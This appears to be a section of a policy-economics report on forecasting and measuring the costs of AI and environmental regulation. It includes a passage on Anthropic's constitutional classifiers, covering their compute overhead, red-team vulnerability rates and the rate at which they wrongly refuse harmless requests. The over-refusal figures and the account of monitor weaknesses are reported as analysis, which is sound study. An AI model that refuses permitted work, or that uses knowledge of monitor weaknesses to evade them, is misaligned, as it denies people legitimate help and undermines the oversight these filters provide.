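Refineries used to add lead to petrol as a cheap way to raise its octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. The United States cut the amount they could use in steps, from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol in late 1982 to 0.1 grams in 1986. From late 1979, each refinery had to meet the limit by itself. Refineries could trade lead permits from late 1982 to the end of 1987, after which each had to meet the limit by itself again. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, estimated that being able to trade permits and save them for later cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

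Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, recorded when each of 378 refineries installed an isomerisation unit, which raises octane without lead, between 1971 and 1995. By 1995, 63 refineries had one. Refineries bought these units almost entirely to replace lead, so adoption is a fairly clean measure of their response to the rules. For refineries that had not yet adopted, they estimated how the chance of doing so in a given year changed with the rules and the refinery's size and equipment.

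A 10% tighter limit was associated with a roughly 40% higher rate of adoption. The form of the rule also changed which refineries adopted. Trading widened the gap in adoption between refineries with low compliance costs and those with high ones. The example has a similar pattern, since developer 2 gains more from a better technique under the tax and developer 3 gains more under the uniform standard. To identify low-cost refineries, the study used the 1983 trades of 114 refineries to predict which were likely to sell permits. The likely sellers' lead in adoption was larger under flexible rules than when each refinery had to comply by itself. Small, simple refineries were much less likely to adopt under flexible rules, because they could buy permits from others.

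Kerr and Newell also found that each 10% increase in the industry's isomerisation capacity reduced the rate of further adoption by 8%. They attribute this to the extra supply of high-octane fuel, which lowered the value of making more. Falling permit prices discourage late adopters of safety techniques in the same way.

The researchers' flexible periods include 1971 to 1978, when there was no trading but refineries also faced no binding individual limits, so the comparison is not purely between permits and standards. They tested dates between 1983 and 1990 for the change in behaviour, and the end of 1987, when trading stopped, fitted best.

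Strict standards can also lead to new techniques. Hounshell and co-authors reviewed controls on nitrogen oxides using patents from Japan, Germany and the United States, and found that inventors in all three countries produced new control technologies only after strict rules were in place. A rule's strictness may therefore matter at least as much as its form, which is consistent with the large effect of tighter limits on refineries.

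### The cost of Anthropic's filters

AI rules are too recent for comparable evidence to exist, but one safety measure has a published cost history. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models that monitor conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The first prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical. The improved version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance.

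*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. Testers tried to break each one, and a vulnerability counted as high-risk when a single method of attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Compute, with the last generation as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
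| Last generation: separate checks of questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with a probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production version uses a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The production probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

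The paper's headline 40-fold saving compares the production version with the second design, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the last generation, the saving is about 29-fold. If the last generation added 23.7%, the production version would add a little under 1%, close to the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The hypothetical developer from earlier, which spends $1 billion a year running its models, would pay about $10 million for the filter instead of $237 million.

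The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from an older system and a small sample. In the researchers' table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and rose between the third design and the fourth. The vulnerability rates are also rough, since testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities in the four designs, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between rounds.

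Some of the saving did not come from safety research. Updating the larger classifier and the software that runs it alone cut the classifier's cost by a factor of three, and the two-stage design brought the total reduction at that step to a factor of 5.4. An evaluator should expect general progress in AI to lower the cost of filters even if no rule encourages it, and should include that reduction in the baseline.

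No law required these filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the first system, gives the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason for them. That policy ties the release of more capable models to adequate safeguards. Anthropic also paid for the compute and lost the goodwill of users it wrongly refused, so it had its own reasons to make the filters cheaper. This history shows that the cost of a safety measure can fall within a year, but it does not show how developers respond to regulation.

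A badly worded design standard could have prevented the production version. A standard written in early 2025 might have required a separate model to check every question and every answer, since that was the best published method at the time. The production version would have broken that rule, because a separate model checks only about one exchange in 18.

### Staying below a threshold

Developers may also reorganise their work to avoid a rule. Suppose duties costing $50 million a year apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and a developer plans a model slightly above that threshold. If a model slightly below it would earn only $30 million a year less, the developer will train the smaller one. The public then gets a slightly weaker model without the safety measures the rule requires. This effect should be concentrated among developers near the threshold, because those far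 above it would not find the change worthwhile.

A developer can also keep the same model and change which compute and spending it counts. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that narrow counting rules encourage developers to move work into activities the rules don't count. They propose counting all the compute and technical spending used for a model, setting a separate threshold for each, and requiring an itemised report that auditors can check. Such checks may be difficult for now because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing rule has an independent technical way to confirm that developers report their compute accurately.

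Counting everything would discourage some safety measures, because a developer near the threshold could cross it by testing more. Casper and colleagues would therefore exempt work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as removing illegal material from training data or testing for national security risks, as long as it does not make the model more capable. The developer would have to justify each exemption in its report.

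Developers that stay below a threshold also distort cost estimates. They aren't on the list of regulated companies and have no compliance staff to count, but they still bear costs from lost sales or awkwardly organised research. An evaluator can look for them by comparing the number of models just below the threshold with the number just above it, and both with the numbers from before the rule.

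## Forecasting compliance costs before a rule takes effect

Officials usually have to estimate a rule's cost before any firm has complied with it. Most estimates for AI rules multiply hours of work by an hourly wage and assume that firms will use today's techniques. Such estimates can be good enough for the first year of a paperwork rule. Over five or ten years they can be badly wrong, because developers change their techniques, as Anthropic did when it cut the cost of its filters about 29-fold.

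### California's rules on automated decisions

In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, prepared for the California Privacy Protection Agency, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of a package of privacy rules. One part covered decisions made by software, such as rejecting a loan or job application. Businesses would have to tell consumers about the software, let them opt out, and explain on request how it had used their data.

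The economists assumed that a programmer at each business would work on this for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. That makes 240 to 360 hours, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year at $91.14 an hour. Each later year would cost 15–30% as much. The hours were the economists' own judgement, guided by what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package. They left out the cost of systems that businesses had already built to comply with earlier privacy law.

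They also didn't know how many businesses used such software, so they tried a quarter, a half and all of the 52,326 businesses that the privacy law covers. The first-year cost ranged from $286 million for the cheapest combination to $1.7 billion for the most expensive. The headline figure was the average, $835 million.

In the forecast, costs fall after the first year, partly because other states' laws would come to require the same work. It leaves out any cheaper ways businesses might find to do that work, as well as some lasting costs. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) pointed out that a business would have to run a human process for everybody who opted out of the automated one. The software might also become less reliable if those people differed from the ones who stayed.

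In 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency limited the rules to software that replaces human judgement in significant decisions. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates that 5,233 businesses will have to comply, at a cost of $448 million over ten years. Repeating the 2024 calculation with the new number of businesses and the original cost per business gives about $143 million for the first year, half the first-year cost of the cheapest combination in the 2024 assessment, and about $430 million over ten years. Nearly all of the fall therefore came from counting fewer businesses.

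The estimate for the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. The agency narrowed the rules and, because it had removed some of the paperwork, cut its estimate of the hours in a cybersecurity audit by 25%. It also corrected the baseline, since existing law already required security measures that shorten an audit. None of the reduction came from a new technique. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, so nobody can yet compare the forecast with a full year of actual costs.

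### Early estimates for the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment covered "high-risk" AI systems and was written before the draft law had separate duties for general-purpose models. According to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), the assessment estimated that technical documentation would cost roughly €20,000 to €30,000 per system and a quality management system about €330,000.

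The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposal for general-purpose models and the strictest text then under negotiation. It assumed a developer would need five extra staff for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. It added $3,000 a day for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, based on the Commission's figures for high-risk systems.

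| Training compute | Investment in the model, € million | Compliance cost, € million | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 61 | 0.8 | 1.34% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | 457 | 1.0 | 0.22% |
| 10^26 operations | 1,993 | 1.4 | 0.07% |

The share falls because investment grows 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles. The investment figures include the full price of the chips, even though a developer can reuse them for later models. If the hardware behind GPT-4 were used for four such models, the share would still be only about 0.7%.

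A larger omission is the research that a developer might need to comply with Article 28b. The article would have required "appropriate levels" of interpretability and corrigibility, meaning that people can understand a model and correct it, but The Future Society costed only the tests for these properties. It rightly excluded work that developers already did, such as training models to avoid harmful speech, because that work belongs in the baseline. The organisation wanted stricter rules than those under negotiation, and its low estimate supported that position. The final Act replaced Article 28b with different duties.

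### Asking language models for an estimate

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three AI models to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours complying with each of several rules would take. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, published the results. One of the rules, proposed by the Biden administration, would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. Officials had estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each.

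| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 for Claude and Grok together | |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Proposed federal reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Rinehart concluded that officials may be systematically underestimating costs. The evidence for this is weak, since ChatGPT's estimates for two of the three rules were below the official ones and nobody compared the estimates with what firms spent. The models may also have learned from the same lobbying letters and official assessments that an evaluator would want to check. Asking several models is still an easy way to find tasks that officials have forgotten, such as the work that continues after the first year, for which all three models gave higher figures than California did.

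*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) also applied the method to AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. Its estimates of the ten-year cost per firm ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, partly because the low figure was for a firm using a system and the high one was for a firm building it. The high figure came from Claude, whose top estimate for a developer's first year was $132,000. Even at twice that cost every year, the ten-year total would be about $2.6 million, less than a third of the high figure.

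### Estimates for frontier AI laws

Rinehart also reports language-model estimates from June 2025 that New York's RAISE Act would require 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work from a frontier developer in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost at most about $560,000, or 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company now subject to the law's main duties. The governor signed the Act that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026), and the legislature has since amended it, so the estimates are for an earlier version.

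California's SB 53 contained auditing requirements for large developers when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) analysed it in August 2025. The final law has none, so a forecast based on the August text would have included auditing costs that the law does not impose.

Some official estimates cover the government's costs but leave out the developers'. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected a proposed California ballot measure to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year for a commission to oversee frontier companies. Fees and penalties paid by the companies would generally cover this. The office also said it was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment in California.

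At the other extreme, some estimates cover the whole economy. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The Chamber used a similar method to extend the law's effects to the whole country. Such models calculate the effects of an assumed compliance cost, so they can't show whether the assumption is right. Scaling a state's costs up to the whole country also risks counting the cost of a system several times when a company needs to build it only once.

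### Why past behaviour can mislead

Even an evaluator with good records of what developers do now could forecast badly. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A statistical relation between, say, prices and investment summarizes many people's decisions, which depend on the policies they expect. If the government changes its policy, people decide differently and the old relation may no longer hold.

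One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms will buy early to get the credit if they think it is temporary, but have no reason to hurry if they think it is permanent. An economist who had only seen permanent credits would therefore underestimate the response to a temporary one.

AI developers could respond to a testing rule in a similar way. If a rule will apply to every model released after January 1, developers have a reason to release in December. The evaluator would see a burst of releases before the rule and a lull after it, and could mistake both for lasting effects. A developer that released four models a year might also release fewer once each one required an expensive test.

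Records of past behaviour are still useful for facts that a rule doesn't change, such as how much computing a filter uses per answer, what share of attacks it stops, or how long a virologist takes to test a model. The evaluator can use these facts to work out what each option would cost under the new rule, and then predict which one the developer would choose.

### Listing the routes to compliance

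Suppose a rule requires a thorough test before each release, and a developer releases four models a year. Outside testers charge $6 million per release. An automated testing system would cost $10 million a year to maintain, plus $1 million per release. The developer could also combine its four releases into two, but would lose $7 million in profit.

| Route | Cost, $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Outside testers, four releases | 24 |
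| Automated tests, four releases | 14 |
| Outside testers, two releases | 19 |
| Automated tests, two releases | 19 |

An estimate based on hours and wages would give $24 million, but the developer would automate the tests and spend $14 million. If the rule required human testers, the developer would combine its releases and spend $19 million. A smaller developer with one release a year would hire the testers for $6 million, because automation would cost $11 million. Multiplying one developer's cost by the number of developers would therefore give the wrong total.

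Compliance staff know the current method best, so the evaluator should ask engineers as well, look at published techniques that nobody has deployed, and get prices from companies that sell testing tools. The evaluator should also list ways of avoiding the rule, such as training a model just below a compute threshold or leaving the market. Genest and Williams expect some companies outside California to stop selling there, which would leave consumers with less choice and wouldn't appear in any count of compliance hours.

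The number of regulated developers can also change. O'Keefe and Frazier note that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023 and that the price of reaching any compute threshold falls steadily as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, the same training run would cost about $35 million three years later, and more companies could afford it. Laws that also have a revenue threshold, like California's SB 53, limit this effect for their main duties.

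### Projecting costs with and without the rule

Techniques usually get cheaper as people use them more. Economists often summarise this with a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative use doubles. If the learning rate is L, the unit cost today is C₀, and cumulative use doubles d times, the later unit cost is

C = C₀(1 − L)^d, where d = log₂(cumulative use later / cumulative use today).

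With a learning rate of 20%, a cost of 100 falls to 80 after one doubling, 64 after two and 51.2 after three.

The rule causes only part of that fall, because developers would have used the technique and learned from it anyway. Suppose the industry has screened 100 billion exchanges between users and models so far, and screening a billion now costs $1 million. Without a rule, it would screen another 300 billion over three years, doubling cumulative use twice. If a rule required developers to screen everything, they would screen another 700 billion over the same period, doubling cumulative use three times. In the third year, they would screen 350 billion exchanges with the rule and 150 billion without it.

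| Method | Cost with the rule, $ million | Cost without it, $ million | Added by the rule, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's unit cost in both cases | 350 | 150 | 200 |
| Learning only in the case with the rule | 179 | 150 | 29 |
| Learning in both cases | 179 | 96 | 83 |

The first method ignores learning and overstates the cost of the rule. The second attributes all the learning to the rule and so greatly understates its cost. In the third, ordinary learning lowers the unit cost from $1 million to $640,000, and the rule lowers it by another $128,000. That further reduction is the induced technical change, and it also saves developers $19 million on screening they would have done anyway.

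A learning rate is only a rough guide to future costs. Use may rise as cost falls because a cheaper product attracts more buyers, in which case requiring people to use it won't make it cheaper. A learning rate estimated from historical data probably already includes general progress in chips and software, so subtracting that progress separately would count it twice.

Some improvements are also too abrupt for a smooth curve to capture. At a learning rate of 20%, a fall like the one in Anthropic's filters would require about 15 doublings of cumulative use, or roughly 35,000-fold growth. To allow for such jumps, the evaluator can add a separate scenario in which a technique now in research papers reaches products.

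### What developers would choose under each instrument

Developers don't always spend less on safety when techniques become cheaper. Suppose the cost curves of the three developers in the earlier example all fall to 51.2% of their original height after three doublings, and the regulator leaves each rule unchanged.

| Rule | Units removed, before and after | Resource cost before, $ million | Resource cost after, $ million |
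|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform standard of seven units each | 21, then 21 | 171.5 | 87.8 |
| 39 tradable permits | 21, then 21 | 126 | 64.5 |
| Tax of $12 million per unit | 21, then 37.6 | 126 | 207.9 |

Spending on safety falls by almost half under the standard and the permits. Under the tax it rises by 65% because developers remove many more units. Their tax bill falls from $468 million to $269 million. An evaluator who applied the learning rate to the original $126 million resource cost under the tax would forecast $64.5 million, less than a third of what developers would spend on safety.

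The calculation uses the same amount of learning for every rule. Developers would probably learn faster under the tax, because they would do more safety work. To account for this, the evaluator can estimate learning from the first forecast of safety work, use the new unit cost to revise the forecast, and repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing much.

### Publishing a range

In the screening example, the estimated added cost in the third year is $83 million, but that depends on guesses about the learning rate and about what developers would have done without the rule. They might have screened only 50 billion exchanges a year, for example. The table shows the added cost in millions of dollars for each combination of these guesses.

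| Learning rate | 150 billion screened in year three without the rule | 50 billion screened without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 |
| 10% | 134 | 212 |
| 20% | 83 | 142 |
| 30% | 47 | 89 |

The evaluator could publish a range of $47 million to $212 million and keep the first row for comparison with an estimate at today's prices. The table also shows that learning more about developers' plans could move the estimate by about $60 million at a 20% learning rate. That information is probably easier to get than a reliable learning rate for a technique that is only two years old.

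A forecast is more useful if it reports each scenario separately and explains what would lead to it. California's assessment instead averaged its three scenarios into one headline figure. Rinehart criticised the averaging and preferred to assume that every covered business would have to comply. That assumption would also have been a single guess, and its estimate would have been ten times too high after the agency narrowed the rule.

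### Checking the figures

Several of the largest errors in these estimates were arithmetic. Genest and Williams found one in the cybercrime forecast that California used to calculate its rules' benefits. Losses from corporate data breaches had grown about 6.3-fold over seven years, or 30% a year. The assessment divided the total percentage increase by eight, got 66% a year, and then compounded it, which would mean 35-fold growth over the next seven years. Correcting the growth rates reduced the forecast of 2036 losses from all types of cybercrime from $105 billion to $9 billion.

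The California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the assessment's method, but noticed that its percentages implied state revenues of about $2 trillion, roughly ten times too high. Rinehart put the ten-year cost of the rules on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion, but the official yearly figures in the same article add up to about $2 billion to $3 billion. Publishing the full calculation would let others catch such mistakes before a legislature relies on them.

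An assessment should also measure costs and benefits against the same baseline. Genest and Williams complained that California's assessment counted most of the projects lost because of risk assessments as an effect of existing law, which made the new rules look cheap, but credited the new rules with large savings from the changes they would bring. If businesses were already doing the work, requiring it adds little cost and little benefit.

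The Chamber of Commerce had a reason to pay for criticism of the rules, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong, and anyone can check the memo's point about growth rates with a calculator. The memo's claims about innovation are much harder to check. It argues that AI could add $400 billion a year to California's economy by 2036, and that stifling even a small part of this would cost tens of billions, but it doesn't estimate what share these rules would stifle.

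The same caution applies to a developer that says a testing rule would cost it $50 million. The evaluator can ask for the parts of the estimate, such as staff numbers, pay, testing hours and releases per year, and compare them with the developer's accounts and its statements to investors. A fixed-price offer from an outside tester sets a limit on what the same test can plausibly cost, though a tester seeking business has a reason to quote low and leave out the developer's own staff time. Bids in a permit market are better evidence, because a firm that exaggerates its costs may have to buy permits it doesn't need.

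Developers' honest estimates can also be wrong. Developers will tend to quote the cost of the technique they know, because nobody has yet had a reason to look for a cheaper one. Asking every developer the same questions about each possible way to comply can reveal that one developer already has a cheaper method.

Officials' own estimates also need checking. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, examined 200 paperwork estimates. One was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high. California's Department of Finance told the privacy agency to file revised figures if significant changes to the rules altered their economic impact, which at least keeps the estimates from becoming outdated after such changes.

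### Automated compliance

AI may become the main new technique for complying with AI rules. O'Keefe and Frazier call this automated compliance. They expect AI agents to follow changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, train staff, write to regulators and do much of the cybersecurity work. Agents could also help researchers understand how a model reaches its decisions. They could attack a model to find its weaknesses, which some developers already use AI to do.

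Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that developers will only be able to comply at the necessary speed and scale by running algorithms that keep an AI system within the rules throughout its life. They add that researchers haven't yet specified exactly how such algorithms would work, so a forecast shouldn't treat them as available today.

Some compliance tasks will be hard to automate. O'Keefe and Frazier give the examples of guarding a data centre, running tests that need human participants, and complying with any rule that sets a fixed waiting period. If a developer has to wait six months before publishing a model's weights, faster paperwork won't shorten the wait.

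The costs that AI doesn't reduce limit how far the total can fall. Suppose a rule costs a developer $20 million a year, made up of $3 million for legal work and reports, $5 million for computer-based tests, $4 million for human testers and $8 million in profit lost to a mandatory delay. If AI cuts the first two items by 90%, they fall from $8 million to $800,000, but the total falls only to $12.8 million.

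Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that AI will bring compliance costs so close to zero that critics of a rule will no longer be able to object to them. He counts paperwork and the judgement and coordination that go with it, but not the changes in behaviour or product design that a rule requires, so his definition would exclude the $8 million from the delay. The remaining $12 million would fall to $4.8 million, and it would approach zero only if human testers were no longer necessary.

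Ohm's dispute with O'Keefe and Frazier is therefore partly about definitions, since they count the cost of redesigning a product to meet a rule. They also expect more of the compliance work to be hard to automate than he does. Ohm accepts that some of it will be, including review by a board or committee, consultation with the public, and compliance with rules so vague that nobody is sure what they require.

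Ohm's essay is mostly about future compliance costs, whereas O'Keefe and Frazier ask what a government should do in the meantime. A developer that has to comply next year pays next year's costs, even if the same work will be nearly free by 2030.

Ohm argues that if AI is too error-prone for routine compliance, the case for regulating it is stronger. That may justify the rule, but it wouldn't make compliance any cheaper. He also warns that cheap compliance may tempt governments to write more complicated rules. If the cost of each requirement fell by 80% and legislators wrote five times as many, developers would spend as much as before.

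### Rules that start once compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some rules should take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work, which they call an automatability trigger. In their example, a law would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover models trained with more than $10 million of compute that make an untrained person at least 50% more likely to succeed at engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Determining whether a model is covered currently takes human experts, whom a large company could afford more easily than a small one.

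The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test was good enough. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every company on fair terms, and produce a summary that people could check. All these numbers are illustrative.

A test that met these conditions could still raise a lot of false alarms. If one model in 200 were dangerous, the test would probably flag that one and about two harmless ones. The 1% limit on missed models would be even harder to verify. To be 95% confident that the test met it, the Secretary would need to see it catch about 300 dangerous models in a row, and that many may not exist. Unless the government used stand-ins or accepted weaker evidence, the law might never take effect.

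The trigger also limits only part of the cost. A company would pay at most $10,000 to learn whether the law covered its model, but if it did, the company would still have to protect the model's weights and give up any income from exporting them. A forecast for such a law should therefore estimate the cost of the test separately from the cost of the restrictions that follow it.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous capability could arrive before the automated test, in which case the law would take effect too late. They also note that somebody could use the test to train a model to engineer pathogens better, by rewarding it whenever the test rated it more dangerous.

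They expect the trigger to encourage companies to build the tools because it promises them a market. That seems right for outside suppliers. But a developer that the law would cover might prefer to leave the work to somebody else, because finishing the tool would bring the law into force. The government could weaken that incentive by adding a date on which the law would start regardless. It could also fund independent work on the tools. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest subsidised compute, early access to restricted models, and advance commitments to buy a tool that works.

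They also suggest that companies that use approved tools properly should get fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied. A company would lose this protection if it fed the tool misleading information. To keep prices down, the government might wait until several suppliers had an approved tool, since a single supplier could charge almost as much as the human experts its tool replaced.

If a law takes effect only once a trigger is met, the evaluator has to forecast the start date as well as the cost. Suppose the law would cost developers $30 million a year once in force, and the chance that the trigger has been met is 10% in the first year, 40% in the second and 70% in the third. The expected cost over the three years is then $36 million. Without the trigger, developers would pay at least $90 million, and more if human experts had to do the tests. The trigger also lowers the expected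 benefit, because the law prevents no harm before it takes effect.

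## Measuring compliance costs after a rule takes effect

Once a rule has been in effect for a year or two, an evaluator can compare the forecast cost with a retrospective estimate, which is based on what firms actually did. The frontier AI laws are too new for that. Most of the evidence comes from American environmental and workplace rules, and it shows both how forecasts go wrong and how hard they are to check.

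### How past forecasts turned out

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000) compared regulators' forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules. The regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. The 1999 working paper of the same title gives more detail on the first 25 rules and counts a forecast as accurate if the later estimate fell within the forecast's own error bounds or within 25% of the forecast.

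| What regulators forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of harm prevented | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The working paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but in the results table the six belong to cost per unit.

The difference between total cost and unit cost matters because a rule can cost less than expected either by adding less work or by making each unit of work less expensive than forecast. Suppose officials expect an AI rule to make developers screen an extra 200 billion exchanges a year at $1 million per billion, for $200 million. Records later show that the rule added only 120 billion, at $500,000 per billion, for $60 million. Of the $140 million error, $80 million comes from the smaller quantity and $60 million from the cheaper technique. Only the $60 million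 is a real saving, because developers either would have screened the other 80 billion exchanges without the rule or did not screen them at all, and in both cases the rule did less good than officials promised.

A 1976 American standard for coke ovens cost less than officials had estimated, mainly because many plants didn't comply with it. Officials also overestimated how many workers a rule on cotton dust would affect.

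The federal environmental and workplace safety agencies overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. Rules that used economic incentives, such as permits or charges, were the exception. Regulators overestimated the costs of seven of the eight such rules in the working paper, and there was too little data to judge the eighth, the American limits on lead in petrol. Unforeseen innovation explained more of the error for these rules than for others.

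Under a tax or permit scheme, firms can save money by using any cheaper method, including ones the forecaster never listed. Forecasters of the sulphur dioxide market assumed that older power stations could burn a mixture with at most 5% low-sulphur coal, but some plants reached 40% after minor changes. A forecast for an AI tax or permit scheme should therefore allow more room for costs to fall than a forecast for a rule that names the technique.

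The evidence for this comes from only eight rules, four of which were not federal: two Californian permit markets and road charges in Singapore and Bergen, Norway. State and foreign agencies overestimated unit costs for six of their seven rules, so the pattern may be partly due to who made the forecast rather than the type of instrument.

Harrington and colleagues also describe ways that rule-making pushes cost estimates up. Companies complain loudly when an estimate is too low, but have little reason to correct one that is too high. Agencies often soften a rule at the last minute without updating the estimate. A long wait before a rule takes effect also gives firms time to find cheaper methods. Audits under the Illinois AI law start 18 months after its signing, so a forecast made at signing would miss whatever developers and auditors learn in that time.

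### Where the forecasts went wrong

In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) searched 28 studies of 13 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules for the causes of forecast errors. The ways firms complied differed substantially from the forecast under nearly 70% of the rules, and at least somewhat under ten of the 13. Most rules had several causes of error, so the counts below add up to more than 13.

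| Cause of the error | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong baseline | 8 | EPA expected petrol to cost almost twice as much as ethanol per gallon by 2022, but their prices stayed close |
| New techniques | 6 | Water suppliers removed arsenic with an iron-based material that was still in trials when EPA wrote the rule |
| Changes in what firms make or how they run | 4 | Some paper mills cut production of bleached paper, which reduced the equipment they needed |
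| Changes to the rule itself | 4 | EPA gave states more options for vehicle inspections three years after its estimate |
| Structure of the industry | 3 | Carmakers negotiated new paints for all their plants at once |
| Problems during the transition | 3 | New crop diseases slowed strawberry growers' switch to other pesticides |
| Options built into the rule | 2 | About a quarter of paper mills met one limit for the whole mill instead of a limit for each unit |
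| Unknown | 9 | Power stations mostly chose a different nitrogen oxide control from the one EPA expected |

Counting on new techniques can also make a cost forecast too low. For its renewable fuel rule, EPA assumed that companies would soon make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste. They didn't, and fuel suppliers had to use more biodiesel and imported sugarcane ethanol instead. An evaluator who assumes that AI agents will soon do most compliance work could underestimate costs in the same way.

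Fraas and colleagues declined to conclude whether regulators' forecasts generally run high or low. They judged that EPA probably overestimated unit costs for at least some firms under four rules and underestimated them under two. They could judge total costs for only three rules. Two of those forecasts were probably too high. The third, for the first years of the sulphur dioxide market, was about right, at $700 million to $1.5 billion a year compared with later estimates of $700 million to $900 million. That market is the favourite example of people who think regulators exaggerate costs, because its permits sold for much less than forecast.

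### Why the average ratio misleads

Reviewers often divide each forecast cost by the actual cost and average the ratios. The average is usually well above one, but *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) showed that unbiased forecasts would also give an average above one.

Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million. The best forecast is $100 million, which is right on average. The forecast divided by the actual cost is 2 if the rule costs $50 million and 0.67 if it costs $150 million. These ratios average 1.33, so an evaluator who averaged them over many such rules would conclude that officials exaggerate costs by a third. The ratio treats the two $50 million errors unequally. It cannot fall below zero however much a rule costs, but it rises without limit as the cost approaches zero. A rule that cost 2% of its forecast would have a ratio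 of 50.

Dividing the actual cost by the forecast gives 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1, so inverting the ratio solves the problem in this case. But it creates the same problem when the forecasts vary and the cost doesn't. If a rule costs $100 million and two officials forecast $50 million and $150 million, the inverted ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. An evaluator should therefore publish each rule's forecast and actual cost in dollars, so that readers don't have to rely on an average of ratios.

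Counting how often forecasts were too high can also mislead. Total cost is a unit cost multiplied by a number of firms or units, and the product of two uncertain numbers has a lopsided distribution. Suppose the cost per developer will be $1 million or $3 million, the number of covered developers will be two or six, and all four combinations are equally likely. The total is then $2 million, $6 million, $6 million or $18 million. The average is $8 million, so an unbiased forecast would be too high three times out of four.

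Simpson therefore tested for bias another way, by fitting a straight line to the actual and forecast costs of 18 rules from the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain. Unbiased forecasts should give a line through zero with a slope of one. The result was

actual cost = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast,

with standard errors of 0.132 for the first number and 0.084 for the second. Both are within one standard error of what an unbiased forecaster would produce.

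Eighteen rules are too few to settle the question, and the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns against reading the result as strong evidence that forecasts are unbiased. The sample is small because few reviews give predicted and actual costs as comparable numbers. Only seven of the 28 rules that Harrington and colleagues reviewed had such numbers. The sample also leaves out rules that never took effect, some of which may have failed because their costs were overestimated.

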